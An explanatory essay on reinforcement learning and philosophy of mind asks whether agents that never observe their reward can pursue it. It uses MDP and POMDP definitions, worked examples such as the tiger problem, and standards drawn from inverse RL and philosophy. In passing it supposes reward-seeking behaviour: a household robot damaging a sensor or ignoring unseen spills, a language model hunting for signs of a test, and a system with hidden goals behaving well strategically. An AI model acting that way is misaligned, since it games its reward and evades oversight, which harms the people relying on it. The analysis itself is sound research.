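# Whether an agent that cannot observe its reward can be said to pursue it

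## Reward functions, reward signals and what an agent sees

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. An agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a chess program, the controller of a robot arm or, in principle, a person or an animal. A reward is a number that scores how well things are going. In most accounts the agent receives its reward after every action, but a designer can also write a rule that scores every situation the agent might end up in and never send the agent the scores. The rule still ranks outcomes, so some ways of acting do better by it than others. It is much less obvious whether the agent *pursues* that reward, partly because the word "reward" covers several different things.

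### The usual picture

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the standard account. It divides the world into the agent, which learns and decides, and the environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation, and picks an *action*. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go back and recharge. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

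A *policy* is a rule for acting, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Policies can involve chance, so the usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. An *observation*, written $o$, is what the agent takes in at a given step. For the can-collecting robot, the observation is the same as the state, so the textbook picture doesn't need a separate term for observations.

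The robot's aim is to do well over time and not just on the next step, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that arrives one step after time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, in that order. Their plain sum is 12. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125, which comes to 2. (A related quantity, *regret*, is the return an agent loses compared with one that knew the true environment from the start.)

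Put the pieces together and the result is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a list of four things:

$$(S, A, T, R)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

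In Sutton and Barto's version, the agent sees its reward at every step, and they record its experience as a sequence of state, action, reward, state, action, reward, and so on. Their "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a "received scalar signal". Read strictly, the hypothesis describes no goal for an agent that receives no signal. But it belongs to a setting where the reward always arrives, so the word "received" may not deserve that much weight.

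### Hidden states

Often an agent can't tell exactly what state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building where one corridor looks much like another. Their model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which adds two items to the list:

$$(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$$

$\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after taking action $a$ and reaching state $s'$. The agent no longer sees $s'$ itself, but it can keep a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the agent's actions and observations so far.

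A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how this works. Four squares stand in a row, and the third is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three squares look alike. It starts on one of those three with equal probability, so its belief state is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It tries to move east. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. If the agent then doesn't see the goal, its belief state becomes (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45), so it has learned something about where it is even though the three non-goal squares look the same.

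In this definition, $R$ still takes the true state as its input, which the agent doesn't have, and nothing else in the definition gives the agent the reward. The policy works from the belief state, which the agent calculates from its actions and observations alone. So a POMDP can contain a reward that the agent never sees. This works for Kaelbling and colleagues because theirs is a planning problem, in which the agent starts with a complete and correct model of the world and its rewards and so doesn't need to learn either from feedback.

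Other papers use the same name for different setups, which makes the differences easy to miss. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) attaches rewards to moves between hidden states and lets the agent's actions depend only on past observations and actions, so the agent again doesn't see its reward. In *Hidden Markov Model Estimation-Based Q-learning for Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2018), the reward also depends on the hidden state, but the agent receives it at every step with some random noise added. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) makes the reward a function of the observation, so an agent that knew the function could calculate its reward from what it observes.

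Some researchers treat a visible reward as the normal case even when states are only partially observable. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the traditional framework assumes that the agent always observes its rewards, and considers partial observability only for states. Vanessa Kosoy draws a similar contrast in her 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, then suggests treating the unseen reward as the general case and a visible reward as the special case in which the observation includes the reward's value. On this convention, an *unobserved reward* is one that exists but whose value is not in the agent's observations. Calling a problem a POMDP doesn't establish whether it has an unobserved reward, which depends on what its observations contain.

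### Four agents that don't see their reward

Kosoy says it is easy to imagine an agent that tries to change things it doesn't directly perceive. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone's life in Africa. She doesn't see it happen and may never find out whether it did. However, evidence about malaria and its victims does exist, and Alice could look for it.

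Kosoy also describes a much simpler agent, which has two possible actions and only ever gets one observation. For example, it might have two buttons, one that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 0, but always see the same blank screen whichever it presses. This agent's reward is *undetectable*, meaning that it is unobserved and that no possible sequence of actions and observations carries any evidence about it.

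*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that washes dishes and does other chores, with feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. When the owner is out or a sensor is broken, the robot can spill water on the floor without getting any feedback. Parisi and colleagues call the process that decides what the robot sees of its reward the *monitor*. In their model, the spill earns a low reward whether or not the monitor shows that reward to the robot.

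The last agent is a language model. During training, a *grader* scores the model's answers. The grader might be a test suite, a human overseer, or a reward model (a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer). The training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, but the score does not appear in the text the model reads.

### Five things "the reward" can mean

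Saying that one of these agents does or doesn't have access to "the reward" could mean any of five things. Suppose the household robot has a rule that deducts 5 points for water on the floor.

- The *reward function* is the rule itself. It exists, on paper or in code, even if the robot never spills a drop.
- The *value on an occasion* is the −5 that the rule gives when a glass goes over on Tuesday afternoon.
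- The *signal to the agent* is whatever reaches the robot. That could be −5 if the owner is watching, nothing at all if she is out, or some other number if a sensor is faulty.
- The *signal to the training algorithm* is the number that reaches whatever process changes the policy.
- The *agent's belief* can be about any of the other four. The robot might be confident that spills cost 5 points but unsure whether it has just spilled anything, or it might expect the owner to notice when she won't.

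In the textbook loop most of these coincide, so it is easy to say "the reward" without specifying which one is meant. The environment produces a value and sends it straight to the agent. Because Sutton and Barto's agent is both the learner and the decision maker, the signal it receives also drives learning.

In the other cases, the reward function and the reward signal do not go together. Alice has something like a reward function, since she knows what she wants, but she gets no signal. An agent in an ordinary MDP can be in the reverse position, receiving a number at every step without knowing what rule produces it. The two-button agent's reward has a definite value every time it presses, but the agent gets no signal. An agent can also know how its reward is calculated without being able to control the calculation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the calculation outside the agent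 because the agent must not be able to change it at will, but adds that the agent often knows a good deal about how it works.

The reward signal an agent receives can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward because of a sensory error or a software bug. For example, a broken sensor might report the maximum reward at one spot in a house, though the true reward there is small. An agent that pursues the observed reward will want to stay at that spot, while one that pursues the true reward will leave if it knows about the fault.

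Whether a language model receives its reward depends on where one draws the line around the agent. If "the agent" means the network together with the algorithm that trains it, then the agent does receive its reward, as in the textbook. If it means only the network, which is what people talk to after training, then the agent receives only text. Sutton and Barto say that the boundary between agent and environment can sit in different places for different purposes. Neither choice is a mistake, but a claim that is true of the network plus its training algorithm may be false of the network alone.

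The network could still have beliefs about its score, even though it never receives the score. It might have learned from its training text that graders exist and what they tend to reward. It could then be *reward-seeking*, meaning that it represents the grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The fact that a training algorithm received a score doesn't establish that the network has these beliefs or acts on them.

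### Predicting a system from its reward

This matters because people often use rewards to predict what an agent will do. If they know that a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, they will expect it to give up its queen if that wins the game. Sutton and Barto reason in the same way when they warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take them and lose the game.

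Researchers also infer the behaviour of language models from their reward. Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), class all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents. Developers penalise these agents for straying from a "base policy", a model that only predicts text. Cohen and colleagues argue that if the base policy is a certain kind of statistical predictor of a trusted policy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. They start from the premise that a reward which differs even rarely from what the designers truly want can lead to very bad outcomes. This inference from reward to behaviour requires that the system pursue the reward in some sense.

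An agent's predicted behavior depends on whether it pursues the reward that the rule assigns or the numbers that reach it. Suppose the household robot knocks over a glass of water while its owner is out and the sensors are off. If it pursues the assigned reward, it has a reason to mop the floor. Parisi and colleagues think it should behave this way, because the spill is just as undesirable when nobody is there to record it. If it pursues the numbers it receives, it can leave the water to dry, and it may even have a reason to damage a sensor that tends to lower them. The reward function is the same in both cases, so knowing it isn't enough to predict what the robot will do.

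The problem is more acute for the language model, because there may be no grader running once it is in use. A developer who rewarded the model when its code passed tests would like to know what it will do with a customer's code that has no tests. It might try to write code that works, write the kind of code that used to pass, or look for signs of a test that isn't there. Each of these behaviors could have earned the same scores in training.

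## Choosing a standard for saying that an agent pursues something

The scores that a language model earned in training can't settle whether it pursues them. Something else has to, and philosophers and computer scientists have looked for it in different places. An agent might pursue something in the sense that:

- its behaviour is the best way to get it (*fit*);
- treating the agent as wanting it predicts what the agent does (*interpretation*);
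- the agent would act differently if something else led to it (*dependence*);
- the agent represents it and uses the representation to choose (*representation*);
- the behaviour exists because it produced that thing in the past (*history*).

### Fit

The simplest standard is whether an agent's behaviour fits a reward function, meaning that no other policy would give a higher expected return. We can check this without looking inside the agent, and it makes no difference whether the agent sees its reward. Researchers also work backwards from behaviour to reward, using *inverse reinforcement learning*. They watch an agent, assume that it acts optimally or nearly so, and try to infer its reward function.

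The same behaviour fits too many reward functions. For example, if a reward function gives zero in every state, every policy earns a total of zero, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, use "degeneracy" for the general problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a reward function as *trivial* if all policies score the same under it. An agent with a trivial reward function is indifferent between policies, so it may happen to act exactly as if it cared about something. A method that always recognised indifferent agents would therefore misjudge some agents that do care, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

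Ruling out trivial rewards doesn't help much. Suppose someone gives the household robot some extra rewards: +9 for walking into the kitchen, −1 for each step it stays there and −10 for walking out. Its discount rate is 0.9 and it starts in the hall. If it walks in and straight out again, the extra rewards come to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it stays for one step first, they come to 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10, which is also 0. If it stays forever, the −1s add up to −9 after discounting, and the total is 0 again. The robot will therefore behave just like one without the extra rewards, even though someone reading its reward function might think it had a reason to visit the kitchen.

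This trick is called *potential shaping*, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as:

$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is a function that gives each state a number (in the example, 10 for the kitchen and 0 for everywhere else). Since $\Phi$ can be almost any function, there are infinitely many such reward functions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for agents that get a bonus for varying their actions. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces those values and makes the agent's policy optimal.

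If all these reward functions lead to the same behaviour, it might not seem to matter which one is "really" the agent's. It matters when the environment changes. Suppose the robot can put a glass down near the edge of a table, and half the glasses fall off. One reward function gives +4 if the glass stays and −4 if it falls, while another gives 0 either way. Both average 0, so they favour the same policies. Then the robot moves to a house with a sloping table, where nine glasses in ten fall. Now the first function gives an average of −3.2 and the second still gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can get as bad as you like. Two reward functions can agree completely in one environment and yet differ by any amount, in another, on the actions whose effects have changed. (This only holds if the reward can depend on the state in which the agent ends up.)

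Fit also excludes some things that look like good goals. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider the task of going all the way around a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. They show that no reward function that depends only on the agent's current state and action makes these two policies better than all the others. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the agent was going before, which the current state and action don't include. So fit is too weak to show that an agent pursues a particular reward, and some goals don't correspond to a reward of the usual kind.

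### Interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard based on prediction. Someone who takes what he called the *intentional stance* towards a system ignores what it is made of, treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. We are justified in saying that the system has those beliefs and desires if this helps us predict its behavior. Dennett used a lectern as an example of something that fails this standard. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already in the best place, but this doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict already.

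*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how far an agent's behavior is directed at a given goal, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. The method starts with a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, like a reward function) and builds model agents that pursue it with different levels of skill but are otherwise as random as possible. MEG is how much better the best of these models predicts what the real agent does than chance would.

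For example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model agent also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, so the mouse's MEG is:

$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that picks at random scores 0.

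The calculation uses only the utility function, the mouse's behaviour and the effects of that behaviour, not anything the mouse receives for getting the cheese. An agent can therefore have a high MEG for a reward it never sees, but MacDermott and colleagues prove that its MEG is zero for anything it has no power to affect.

MEG can give high scores too easily, though. Suppose the two-button agent is wired to press the left button every time, and the left button happens to give the reward. The agent scores 0.69 for a single press and about 69 for a run of a hundred, even though its wiring has no connection to which button gives the reward. It gets the same scores if the right button gives the reward instead, because MEG scores the worst possible performance as highly as the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that scores for the worst performance could be made negative, but the agent would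 still score high when the left button gives the reward.

MEG also does not reliably distinguish a goal from the means to it. An agent that affects an outcome only through an intermediate step always scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. So if Alice's donations affect malaria only through the money that reaches the charity, her behaviour will look at least as strongly aimed at the charity's bank account as at saving lives. This seriously limits MEG's use for unobserved rewards, because the visible steps towards the reward will always look like goals too.

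Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, judge an interpretation by whether it is consistent with how the system works inside, rather than by how well it predicts. They first map each internal state of the system to a set of beliefs about some hidden state. The mapping is consistent if, whenever an input changes the system's internal state, the new state maps to the beliefs that one should hold after that input according to probability theory. The system must also always take the action that is optimal given those beliefs and some reward function. If both conditions hold, they say that one can interpret the system as solving a POMDP.

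One of Biehl and Virgo's examples is a machine whose whole internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It receives a 1 or a 2 at each step, updates its number by a fixed formula, and outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If we interpret the number as the probability that a hidden state is "1", the machine perfectly solves a decision problem that researchers have studied since the 1970s. Biehl and Virgo note that the machine never observes the rewards of that problem. The rewards don't have to exist physically, because they are part of the interpretation.

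An agent can clearly optimise a reward without receiving it in this sense of "optimising". But the sense is strange, because the interpretation depends only on the machine and not on its surroundings. Biehl and Virgo accept that a machine's beliefs could be entirely wrong about its environment, and that a machine with no outputs could still have "actions" in the interpretation. They also require perfect reasoning and perfect choices, which probably rules out every animal.

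*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses only a system's outward behaviour as evidence, not its internal states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness depends on how well an observer's model fits the system, so there is no objective fact to measure. That seems right if the standard is interpretation, but it is a problem for anyone who has to judge a system before it does something new. Two observers might attribute different goals to the system, predict its behaviour equally well so far, and disagree about what it will do next.

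### Dependence

Two such observers could settle their disagreement by changing something and seeing what the system does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on this idea. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's "behaviour" fits the goal of stopping the water perfectly, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas the firm would change its prices if its customers changed.

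In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these numbers swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left. It will also start choosing left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

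Kenton and colleagues' approach can also separate goals from means, which MEG has trouble doing. The mouse cares about its position because position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the setup is changed so that the mouse gets the same amount of cheese wherever it stands, it no longer has a reason to react to changes in the ice. To find out whether an agent pursues something for its own sake, then, one removes that thing's further effects and checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in how its actions bring that thing about.

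If an agent can't observe its reward, changing the reward tests whether the agent pursues it only if the agent knows about the change. Suppose the malaria charity's nets stopped working and nobody told Alice. She would keep giving, and nobody would conclude that she didn't care about saving lives. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the mouse is aware of changes to the ice and the cheese, for instance because it has learned about them over many trials. The tester therefore has to give the agent new information about what leads to the reward and see whether the agent acts on it.

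The standard has odd implications for systems that can't adapt. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most reinforcement learning systems, because a policy usually stops adapting when training ends.

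Whether we include the process that created the agent can matter a good deal. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make content recommendation safer by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's real clicks. This is meant to remove the system's incentive to change people's opinions so that they click more. But if the designers fit the model to data from past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model, and therefore the reward and the policy that training produces. So the system as a whole still adapts to how it influences people, even though it never observes a real click.

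A frozen policy can be less rigid than a thermostat. Experimenters have told language models that a different kind of answer would score well, then checked whether the models' answers changed without further training. This is a fairly direct way to apply the standard to the network alone.

### Representation

Two systems could respond identically to every test so far and still work differently inside. One might work out which answer a grader would prefer, while the other has a huge collection of habits that happen to produce the same answers. The difference could matter a lot in an untested situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems get more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to behave well. These are reasons to examine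 what a system represents and whether it uses that representation to choose.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) gives a philosophical version of this. On their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. This means that when the agent represents it as happening, by seeing it or coming to believe that it has happened, the representation contributes to a learning signal in the agent's brain. The reward here is the thing itself, such as a friend's recovery, not a number that someone sends to the agent. Belief is enough to produce learning, so Alice can desire to save a life without seeing it saved.

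Patrick Butlin applies similar ideas to machines in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024). He argues that reinforcement learning systems can have a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons. Such a system represents the outcome it is heading towards and chooses its actions partly because of the consequences its model predicts.

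However, "representing the reward" is ambiguous. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state and updates it after every step. A household robot trained this way might store a low number for "walk fast while carrying a glass". That number would represent how good the action is, and the robot would use it to choose, without representing water on the floor. A robot that instead predicted the spill and looked up the penalty for it could apply the same rule the first time it had to carry a bucket.

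Aronowitz argues that someone who found all of an agent's stored rewards and expected values could still miss some of what it values. In her example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist who says the dietary laws don't matter. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", where someone else might ask whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz thinks Masha still values parts of her old life, and that this value lies in how she divides up her options, since the question she asks affects what she eats. If that's right, an investigator who searched an agent for a "reward" label might miss some of its goals.

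An agent can also represent a goal without having it. A security guard knows what burglars want and uses that knowledge in his work, but he doesn't want to rob the building. Similarly, a language model that has read about graders will represent what they reward. To pursue a high score, it must pick its answers *in order to* score well, and finding the representation doesn't show whether it does.

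### History

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but we naturally say they are for pumping, not thumping. Philosophers of biology such as Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan explain this by looking at the past. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, whereas the noise didn't help anyone survive. On this view, a behaviour is aimed at a result if it exists because it produced that result before.

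This standard explains how something can fail at its purpose, since a diseased heart is still for pumping even if it can't pump. Another advantage is that it doesn't require the agent to observe or represent anything. A training algorithm that receives scores and strengthens whatever led to high ones could give a network's behaviour a purpose in this sense, though the network itself never receives the scores.

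A random number generator could, by coincidence, produce exactly the same parameters as a trained language model. The two networks would answer every question identically and through the same internal processes, but only one would have been trained. Donald Davidson described a human version of this case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a perfect copy of him. Whether such a copy has goals is a good philosophical question, but someone deciding whether to let the accidental network run a power station would have no reason to worry about it more or less than about the trained one.

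An agent's history can also leave its goal unclear. Frogs catch flies by snapping at small dark moving things. Earlier frogs survived because these things were usually flies, so one could say that a frog aims at flies, at food, or at small dark moving things. If code that passed its tests during training nearly always worked, the training history similarly leaves it unclear whether the model aims to pass tests or to write working code.

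### Wanting what one will never see

None of these five standards requires the agent to observe its reward. One might think they all should, because it's hard to see how something could be my goal if I'll never find out whether I achieved it.

People often pursue goals whose outcomes they will never observe. Suppose a woman makes a will that leaves her house to her nephew. She checks the wording and changes lawyers when she hears that hers is careless. She gets what she wanted only if the nephew gets the house, but she will be dead by then and won't observe whether he does. She must have wanted more than the comfortable feeling of having made a will, since she could have had that feeling by staying with the careless lawyer and asking no more questions.

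In another example, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), I meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and I strongly want her to recover. We never meet again, and she recovers much later, when I have forgotten about her. Parfit doubts that her recovery makes *my* life go any better. He may be right, but it is still true that I wanted her to recover and that she did.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines an experience machine that can give you any experience you like. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you were floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would have all the evidence that you had written a novel, even though you hadn't. Nozick expected that most of us wouldn't plug in, because we want to do certain things, not merely to have the experience of doing them.

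Not everyone shares this reaction. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, and found that many would rather stay. Perhaps people refuse the machine in the original thought experiment partly because they dislike big changes. But the argument here only requires that someone could want to actually write a novel, rather than just seem to write one, and it is easy to understand a person who turns the machine down for that reason.

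Whether the woman gets what she wants is like the reward's value on an occasion, and what she finds out is like the signal. The reward can be high when there is no signal, as with the will, or low when the signal is high, as in the machine. These examples show that observing success isn't part of what it means to want something. They don't show that any artificial agent has desires, because they are about people, who already have an idea of what a house or a novel is.

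### Could a goal that nothing corrects be idle?

A more serious objection is that a goal seems to guide an agent by correcting its behaviour. The agent acts, sees how far it still has to go, and tries again. If a thermostat could never sense the temperature, we wouldn't say that it was trying to keep the room warm. Similarly, if nothing that happens can ever lead an agent to change course, then saying that its goal is to get the reward may be an empty description.

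This is a good objection to some cases, but not to the woman with the will, because she corrected her behaviour when she changed lawyers. She couldn't observe the final result, but she could learn about the steps that lead to it. Similarly, Alice can't observe her reward, but she could read a study of mosquito nets, learn more about what gets the reward, and switch charities.

An agent could also need no correction. Kaelbling and colleagues' planning agents already know what earns reward, so they only have to infer their hidden state from experience. Their reward function determines which plan they choose, and a different reward function would usually lead to a different plan.

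So we should separate two things that a goal can do. It can *select* an action, given what the agent believes, and it can *correct* an action in light of what happens. Suppose the two-button agent now makes choices, unlike the wired version, and starts out 90% confident that the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, and 10% confident of the reverse. Pressing left has an expected reward of 0.9 and pressing right has 0.1, so it presses left. It will always see the same blank screen, so it will never revise this belief, and its goal will never correct its action. But the goal does select the action, because the same goal would have made the agent press right if it had started out 90% confident in the right button.

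If the agent thinks each button is equally likely to give a reward, both have an expected reward of 0.5, and every policy looks equally good to it. The reward therefore can't be what makes it press one button rather than the other, so I think the objection is correct in this case. The goal has no effect on the agent's choice because the reward is undetectable *and* the agent has no prior opinion about which button is more likely to give it. If only one of these conditions held, the goal could still affect the choice.

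### Verdicts on the four agents

Dependence seems the most useful standard for judging a particular system. It addresses how the system will behave when something changes, which is what an evaluator most needs to know, and it can separate a reward from the visible steps that lead to it. However, it requires the tester to be able to change what the agent believes. Where that isn't possible, or where the system might recognise a test, evidence about representation becomes more important. Fit and interpretation help generate candidate goals, and history helps explain where a goal might have come from, but none of these can show on its own that the system will keep pursuing a goal.

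The table applies all five standards to the four agents. The candidate goals are saving lives for Alice, the payout for the two-button agent, obeying the rule against spills (seen or unseen) for the robot, and the grader's score for the language model. The two-button agent here is the one whose wiring makes it press left, and the left button is the one that pays. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on further calculation or experiment.

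| Standard | Alice | Two-button agent | Household robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Only if no other use of her money would save more lives | Yes, by luck | Depends on whether its policy is optimal when unseen spills count* | Depends on how close its scores come to the highest possible* |
| Interpretation | Yes | Barely: "it always presses left" predicts just as well | Depends on what it does when the owner is out* | Unclear: several goals predict the same behaviour in training* |
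| Dependence | Yes, if she would switch charities on learning that the nets had stopped working | No: it would press left whichever button paid | Depends on whether it would act differently if it learned that spills no longer cost points* | Depends on whether new information about the grader changes its answers* |
| Representation | Yes | No | Depends on whether it represents spills or only the value of its actions* | Depends on whether it represents the grader and uses this to choose* |
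| History | Probably not: lives saved in the past don't explain why she gives | No, unless someone chose the wiring because left pays | Partly, if training used the spills that the monitor showed* | Partly: training favoured high scores, but may have favoured working code equally* |

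## Working out the best policy when the payoff is never shown

To tell whether the household robot's policy fits a rule that counts unseen spills, we need to know which policy is best under that rule. We can work this out even if the robot never sees a score. Suppose it hears a glass fall behind it and thinks there is a 60% chance that the glass was full. It knows that it loses 5 points if there is water left on the floor and 1 point if it stops to mop. If it leaves the floor alone, it loses 0.6 × 5 = 3 points on average, so it should mop.

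The robot can do this because it knows its reward function and assigns probabilities to what it can't see. The same method works when the agent has to plan many steps ahead and can give up some reward to get better information. An agent that has to learn the reward function itself faces a harder problem.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the method with a small puzzle. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns a reward of +10, and opening the tiger door earns −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side otherwise. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random and the game continues.

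The agent never observes its payoff. It has only two possible observations, a tiger on the left and a tiger on the right. After it opens a door, it gets one of these at random, whether it was mauled or won the prize.

The agent starts with a *prior*, its probabilities before it has any evidence. Here the prior is 0.5 for each door. After each action $a$ and observation $o$, it updates its belief state $b$ by Bayes' rule:

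$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o) \sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the world is now in state $s'$, before taking the new observation into account. The agent multiplies this by the probability of observing $o$ in that state, then divides by the overall probability of $o$ so that its beliefs add up to 1. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. The tiger doesn't move while the agent listens, so the new probability that it is on the left is:

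$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left again, this rises to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97.

Next, the agent averages the reward over the hidden states, weighting each state by its probability:

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, R(s, a)$$

With no information, opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45. If the agent hears one sound on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than the reward of −1 for listening again. After two sounds on the same side, opening the opposite door has an expected reward of about 6.7.

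The immediate reward isn't enough to choose an action, because listening only pays off later. So the agent also has to consider the beliefs it might have after its next observation. If $V_t(b)$ is the most it can expect to earn from belief state $b$ with $t$ moves left, then:

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[\rho(b, a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a, b)\, V_{t-1}(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the belief state after taking action $a$ and observing $o$. With no moves left, the value is 0, so the agent can work backwards from the end.

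On its last move, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. At exactly 90%, opening is worth 9 − 10 = −1, the same as listening. With two moves left, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best first move is always to listen. Suppose the agent is already 97% sure and there is no discounting. If it opens a door now, it expects 6.7, but then the tiger moves and the agent's best last move is to listen, for a total of 5.7. If it listens first, there is an 83% chance that what it hears agrees with what it heard before, which makes opening worth 9.4. Otherwise its certainty falls to 85% and it should listen again. The expected total from listening first is −1 + 0.83 × 9.4 − 0.17 × 1, or about 6.6.

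If listening is right 85% of the time, the best policy in the long run is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the other door. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five. An agent that could open only one door, and didn't mind waiting, would do better with a lead of three even at 85% accuracy. After subtracting the penalty for listening, it would average about 5.2, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. But when the game repeats, the agent earns more per move with a lead of two (about 1.08 against 0.98) because it gets to the next prize sooner.

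### What the agent has to remember

To follow the best long-run policy for the tiger problem, an agent needs only a counter that goes up each time it hears the tiger on the left and down each time it hears the tiger on the right. It doesn't need any probabilities while the policy is running.

Sinha and Mahajan (2024) explain in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that an agent can plan on a summary like this instead of its whole history, and lose nothing, if the summary meets two conditions. It must determine the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of what the summary will be after the next step. The belief state always meets these conditions, and so does the counter.

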